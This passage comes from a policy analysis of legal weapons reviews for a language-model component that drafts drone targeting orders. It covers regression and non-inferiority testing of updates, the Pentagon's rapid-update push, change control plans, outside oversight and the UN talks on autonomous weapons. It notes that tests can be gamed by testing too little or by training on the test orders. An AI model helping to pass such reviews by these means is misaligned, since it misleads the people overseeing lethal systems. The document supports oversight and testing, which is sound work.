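| New reference data | Equivalence check on orders that do not involve the new entries, and new test orders for those that do | The data should change some forms and leave the rest alone |
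| Altered settings | Regression test | A higher temperature can turn a reliable answer into an occasional error |
| Compression | Regression test | Failures can move to other orders even if the average stays the same |
| New hardware or serving software | Equivalence check | The forms should not change at all |

If a change fails the check or test listed for it in the table, it moves up a level. For example, a new type of GPU that alters even one form in an equivalence check needs a regression test, and a compressed model that fails its regression test needs a new legal review.

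The purpose of a change can matter more than its technical type. A one-word edit to the instructions that adds "truck" to the approved targets changes the expected use, so it needs a new legal review. So does a map that extends the component's use to another country, or a setting that switches off one of the software limits. Routine updates to the list of protected sites, however, should not wait for a lengthy test, because the delay could endanger a clinic that opened last week. The army should automate the checks on these updates.

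The legal review of each new release can be as short as the one Buchan accepts at adoption, because the rules on distinction and precautions do not change with the model. This should answer any objection from a supplier that reviewing every release is excessive. The army only has to renew the evidence. If it installs several updates at once, it should test them together, because that is the configuration operators will use.

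### A regression test with 3,000 orders

Suppose testers run the old and new versions of the tasking component on the same 3,000 orders. The old version makes three legally relevant failures and the new one makes nine.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 2,989 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 1 |

The new version has repaired two failures and introduced eight. The other 2,990 orders gave the same result in both versions, so they cannot show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the ten changed results would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is

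$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = 2 \times \frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

Statisticians call this calculation the exact McNemar test. By convention, they treat a difference as significant only if $p$ is below 0.05. A report could therefore truthfully state that the test found "no significant difference", even though the number of failures has tripled.

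The test was too small to reliably detect a change in the failure rate. If the update really introduced and repaired failures at the observed rates, a test with 3,000 orders would detect the change only about 36 per cent of the time, and a test with 6,000 orders about 73 per cent of the time.

### Why the update has to show that it is no worse

The usual test assumes that the two versions are equal unless the results show a difference, so a programme office that wanted the update could improve its chances of passing by testing less. With only 100 orders, a version that fails three times in 1,000 would have a 74 per cent chance of producing no failures.

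The army should instead require evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Medical researchers use such non-inferiority tests when they compare a new drug with an established one. The best estimate from the example is six additional failures in 3,000 orders, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. At 95 per cent confidence, the increase could be as large as about 0.37 points. If the army tolerates an increase of at most 0.1 points, or one extra failure per 1,000 orders, the update fails the test.

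This standard is demanding. If the testers ignore repairs and count only new failures, 3,000 orders are just enough to meet a margin of one in 1,000, provided there are no new failures. A good update may fail by chance, and the army will then have to test it on more orders. That seems acceptable, because operators can normally keep using the approved version in the meantime. The contract should guarantee this by giving the army the right to run the old weights after the supplier has retired them.

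If the old version has a security flaw that the enemy is exploiting, being no worse than the old version is too low a standard, and delaying the update may be dangerous. The new version should have to meet the original failure limit on its own, in this case and every other, because a component can be no worse than its predecessor and still fail too often.

Before comparing the versions, testers should run the old version twice and compare the results. Suppose the component samples at random and 30 of the 3,000 orders each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The old version will fail on an average of three orders per run, usually different ones each time. Between two runs of the same version, testers should therefore expect about three new failures and three repairs. Some of the eight new failures in the example could be due to this randomness. To check, testers can run each order several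 times on both versions and compare how often it fails.

With temperature zero and deterministic serving, two runs of the old version should give identical outputs. If they don't, something in the test set-up is changing between runs, such as a date that the software inserts into the instructions, and the testers should fix this first. If the outputs are identical, the update caused all eight new failures, whatever the value of $p$.

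A lawyer and an engineer should therefore read all eight forms. If the forms have nothing in common, the statistics are the best guide. If the model ignored a cancellation in all eight, the army has found a specific defect and should not install the update until the engineers have corrected it.

The choice of test orders can also favour one version. Engineers often build a regression test from past failures they have already corrected, so the old version passes nearly all of it. The new version may look worse only because nobody has tuned it to these orders. If the supplier later trains on the test orders, the test will favour the new version instead. The army should keep the orders secret and replace some of them after each update.

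### The pressure to update quickly

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, said it cannot work with models that are "months or years old". Its chief digital and AI office must arrange with suppliers for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. Defense Secretary Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

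Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the American policy on weapons reviews are internal rules, so on a plain reading the board could waive the retest of an updated weapon, and perhaps its legal review. There appears to be no public report that it has done either, and a waiver would not make an unlawful attack lawful. In June, Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks of a revised directive that compressed testing.

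The 30-day target is compatible with careful testing if the department applies it sensibly. The strategy requires suppliers to make rapid deployment possible, but it does not expressly require every weapon to use the newest model. Staff who write reports could switch to a new model at once while the tasking component stayed on its approved version. The strategy also calls for modular systems whose parts the department can replace quickly, which would make it easier to go back to the old model if the new one failed.

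Retesting also takes much less work than the first test, because the lists of acceptable forms already exist. At the 15 minutes per scenario assumed earlier, replacing 600 of the 3,000 orders after each update would take a lawyer and an officer 150 hours each, or just under four working weeks. Two pairs could finish in two weeks. Meanwhile, the army could run the new version alongside the old one on real orders, record the new version's forms and send only the old version's forms to the operators. This would test the update on the kind of order it will receive.

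A shortage of staff may be the bigger obstacle. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That office does not conduct the legal reviews, but the department seems to have expanded its use of AI faster than its oversight.

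The Pentagon's newer instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, is more careful. It encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must record the models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software. A human must approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions.

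For the tasking component, this approval would cover an AI system's change to the program that checks the forms. It would probably not cover replacing the language model, because nobody generates a new model by editing code. A different provision is more useful for updates because it requires parts of the department that use AI to verify its performance against benchmarks before deployment and monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. Monitoring could reveal a change that the supplier forgot to report, but a benchmark of average performance would hardly change if failures rose from one to three in 1,000. Monitoring should also include counts of corrected and rejected forms, which are likely to rise sooner.

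Companies can also change a system on their own initiative. Under the June 2026 presidential order, agencies must prevent such changes if they would "materially modify" the system, but the White House did not define the term. Contracts should therefore list the changes that need approval. For a component that affects targeting, the list should include changes to any part of the configuration.

### Approving a plan for changes in advance

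American medical regulation offers a way to allow quick updates while keeping control over them. Since the end of 2022, the law has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make these modifications without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one. In its December 2024 guidance on devices with AI, the FDA recommended that plans contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify.

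McKee and Colclough want something similar for weapons. They discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The Army may have to update the weapons' software within hours, and a single office at headquarters could not review such changes fast enough. One of their proposals is that headquarters review the basic system once and legal staff in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly.

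Delegation alone would not solve the technical problem, since a legal adviser near the front has even less access to engineers than one at headquarters. A change plan would give that adviser tests and pass marks that specialists had chosen beforehand. For the tasking component, it might look like this:

| Planned change | Condition for using it without a new legal review |
|---|---|
| Updated map of the approved area | Software finds no missing protected sites, and orders that do not involve the new entries produce identical forms |
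| Clearer instructions for the two approved target types | No new legally relevant failures on 3,000 secret orders |
| Same model on a new type of server | Identical forms for all 3,000 orders |
| New model, language, target type or region | Not covered |

Besides saving time, the plan has the advantage that the reviewer sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result or needs the update urgently. A party to the Protocol could also defend the plan under Article 36, because the state would have assessed the permitted changes in advance and limited them to those that preserve the basis of its finding.

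The comparison with medical devices is imperfect, however. The FDA is independent of device manufacturers, whereas a defence ministry usually reviews weapons that it is buying and wants to use. Someone outside the programme office should therefore confirm that each update has met the plan's conditions. Hospitals can also often find out whether a device has misdiagnosed a patient, while an army may never learn whom a strike killed. Finally, enemies adapt to software updates in ways that diseases do not, for example by putting tyres on tanks.

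The biggest limitation of change plans is that they work only for changes whose purpose somebody can specify. Replacing a model with whatever the supplier releases next is not a specific modification, and the new model may behave differently in ways that none of the planned tests measure. Change plans can therefore speed up many small updates, but not the 30-day replacement of whole models that the Pentagon wants.

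Approving emergency restrictions in advance needs care when a system contains a language model, even though the restrictions are meant only to reduce what the weapon may do. Removing "radar" from the permitted target types, for example, could cause the same error as with the radar van. An emergency change should stop the affected orders before they reach the model. Operators can then fill in those forms by hand until the engineers have tested a correction.

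## How an outsider can judge whether a review was adequate

A legislator, ally or auditor who wants to know whether an army tested its tasking component properly usually cannot read the legal weapons review, and often cannot find out whether there was one.

### Why reviews stay out of sight

Article 36 requires a state to assess a new weapon, but not to publish the result or report it to anyone. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) described reviews as national procedures with no international oversight or established standards, and said that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. There is still no international body that checks weapons reviews the way inspectors check nuclear material or chemical plants.

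The usual count of states that review weapons is fewer than 20, but it includes only those that have made their reviews known. It is hard to update because no rule obliges a state to announce that it has started or stopped. The true number may well be higher, but even if it were 40, more than three-quarters of the Protocol's parties would still be failing in their duty to review weapons. That duty applies even to the parties that develop no weapons, because it also covers weapons they buy.

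Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who read the finding for the tasking component would learn that the drones never search within 500 metres of a listed clinic, and could park a launcher next to one. The supplier also has trade secrets to protect. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a careful review took place or none did.

### What a state can disclose

Goussac and Liivoja see reviews as a way to build confidence between states, because reviews are the main way a state can show that it can use its military AI lawfully. They accept that states have good reasons to withhold the outcome and the technical details. A state can still explain how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. For a language model, it should also explain which changes trigger a new review.

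An army could publish a statement like this invented one about the tasking component: "Lawyers outside the programme office reviewed this software before purchase and again before fielding. A minister accepted the failure limit before testers tried 6,000 different orders. Any new language model requires a new legal review." An enemy would learn nothing from this about the permitted targets or the wordings that confuse the model. The results for each kind of order should stay secret, because an enemy could use them to look for weaknesses.

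The army could also publish a cryptographic hash of the signed finding. If a strike later goes wrong, an investigator with security clearance could use the hash to check that the finding has not been rewritten since the strike. The hash would not show whether the review was adequate.

An army could also help outsiders by publishing how many reviews it completed each year, how many led to restrictions and how many followed a software change. A year without rejections would prove little, since good reviewers often get a design changed before they have to reject it. An outsider would have much more reason for concern if the army introduced 12 new language models in a year without any new reviews.

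### Questions to ask

An outsider can put the following questions to a defence ministry without asking for secret details of the weapon.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Did the review cover the language model or only the drones? | "The drones already had approval" or "The software only supports decisions" |
| When did the review take place? | After the army signed the contract or began to use the component |
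| Who made the finding, and who can overrule it? | The manager responsible for delivering the component on time |
| Who accepted the failure limit, and when? | Nobody in particular, or somebody who had already seen the test results |
| How many different orders did testers use? | Only a number of runs, or an average accuracy score |
| How often did operators catch planted errors? | "A human always confirms the task" |
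| Which changes trigger a new review? | "Only new functions" |
| Who can stop all units from using the component after a failure? | Only the supplier, or each unit for itself |

A ministry can reasonably reply "That is classified" when asked about planted errors, but that is a poor answer when it is asked who made the finding. It can also give false answers, so the questions work best if someone with clearance then checks what it said against a few randomly chosen files.

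An ally that wants to use the component must conduct its own review, so it needs more than answers to its questions. In return, it can share its own test results. Boulanin argued that the high cost of testing gives states a strong reason to cooperate. If two armies use the same configuration for the same kinds of orders, and each has tested 3,000 different orders without a failure, their combined results support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that each army's results support alone.

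### Who could do the checking in the United States

Within the Pentagon, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is best placed to check a review. The director reports to the defense secretary rather than to the officials who buy weapons. The office approves test plans and evaluates the results, while the armed services run most of the tests. It can therefore judge whether 3,000 orders were enough for a test, but it does not decide whether a weapon is lawful.

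In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. This year's budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. An office of 46 people that oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles can't examine every new language model within 30 days of its release, but it could check a few of the most dangerous uses in depth.

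The department has created new posts for autonomous systems, but their task is to get such systems into service. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. The command could become a good source of data on failures, but it should not judge its own weapons.

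Congress is independent of the department and can demand classified briefings, withhold money or send in its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office, but it has to know what to ask about. The notices it receives about waivers of senior review would never mention the tasking component, which needs no waiver as long as it counts as semi-autonomous. Because a new combatant command requires legislation, lawmakers could insist that the department publish its review procedure in return for approving the planned command. This leverage is limited because, according to the memo Vincent obtained, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

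### The Senate committee's provisions

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would put senior review into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and comply with international law. The draft would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

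Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a Democratic bill. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also made the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The office could hardly do this properly without more staff.

For an outsider, the repository of failures and near misses would be the most useful provision, because it would allow a check on the review's own figures. Suppose a reviewer accepted a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the repository then recorded four faulty forms from the first 5,000 orders. The expected number is 0.5. If failures are independent, the chance of four or more is

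$$1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}+\frac{0.5^3}{6}\right)\approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 per cent. Either the failures share a cause or the accepted rate was wrong, and both deserve an investigation. An empty repository would be much weaker evidence that the rate was right, because units may not notice or report their errors.

The committee's draft is not law, and it remains uncertain which of these provisions will survive in the final act.

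### Where the UN talks stand

The draft that the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. A new language model in the tasking component could easily be such a modification.

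Stop Killer Robots pointed out in March 2026 that the "should" was weaker than the law that already binds most states, since Article 36 makes reviews a legal obligation. The paragraph on reviews used "must" in the final report, which the experts adopted on 4 September. But according to a United Nations transcript from that day, Turkey stated that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to the Protocol, so on this reading "must" adds no obligation for it. Turkey also understood that the report did not require anyone to share source code or training data.

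*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats weakened other parts of the text, deleting wording on "predictable and reliable" operation during the final 15 hours. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the same report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), adds that they removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

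The deletion is odd, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains similar safeguards. The United States may accept such wording in a policy it can rewrite but not in a text that could become a treaty. The deleted phrase would have needed a definition for language models anyway, because a component can have a stable failure rate even if nobody can predict its individual outputs.

The report's more serious gap is that it left open when and how states should review updates, the most important question for software that changes every few months. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, France listed legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing among the elements missing from the report. The United States agreed that the experts had run out of time to settle the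 question of modifications.

The report does settle whether capability or intent makes a weapon autonomous, which affects the tasking component. According to the chair, Robert in den Bosch, its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description also distinguishes a particular formation that personnel have identified from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Drones given only "rocket launcher" and a large search area would fall within the description. Under the American directive, an official might classify the same weapon as semi-autonomous because of its intended use.

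The review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch considered the report incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and most governments at the conference wanted a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support early in the week. However, any of the 128 parties can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

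The experts have a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

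### Is national review enough?

Russia told the September meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It would let each state decide what form human control takes. If no new rules are necessary, controlling these weapons depends almost entirely on states applying the existing rules well, and the weapons review is where they are supposed to do so before anyone uses the weapon.

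There is a good case for this view because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not depend on the technology, and a reviewer can apply them to components that treaty drafters did not foresee. Reviews also cover more software than the proposed treaty would. The UN text concerns weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a language model that summarises drone reports and leaves out a school. A party to the Protocol already has to review that tool if forces use it for targeting. A treaty might also fail to bind the states with the most advanced weapons.

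Goussac and Liivoja agree with many supporters of a treaty that reviews are essential. Mexico, one of the states leading the push for a protocol, argued that legal reviews are necessary to identify in advance the conditions under which use is lawful, according to another United Nations transcript. But Goussac and Liivoja consider reviews insufficient for two reasons. First, breadth of use, frequent updates, unreliable test methods and dependence on companies make AI harder to review than a missile, though better testing and contracts can reduce these problems. Second, a review is a procedure for applying the law, so even with perfect tests it cannot create a missing rule or make states agree on how to read an existing one.

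Honest reviewers in two states could examine the same test results for the tasking component and disagree. One might accept an expected 0.05 faulty tasks per campaign and the other 0.5, and no rule would show that either was wrong. They could also disagree about whether an operator who confirms 30 targets with one button has really selected them. Both findings would normally be secret, so neither state would learn of the disagreement.

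A reviewer who applies present law also cannot find a weapon unlawful for breaking a rule that has only been proposed. The ICRC (2026), for example, wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. A state could adopt both limits as its own policy. The tasking component, restricted to rocket launchers and radars, would satisfy both.

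Goussac and Liivoja have the better argument. Russia's position would be stronger if states reviewed their weapons openly enough for others to see that existing law was working, but most are not known to review them at all. A treaty alone would not solve this either, since a state could sign it and still keep its test results secret. States could be more open before 2028. The United States told the September meeting that it supported voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India also wanted states to share their practices. They could start by telling each other which software changes lead to a new review.
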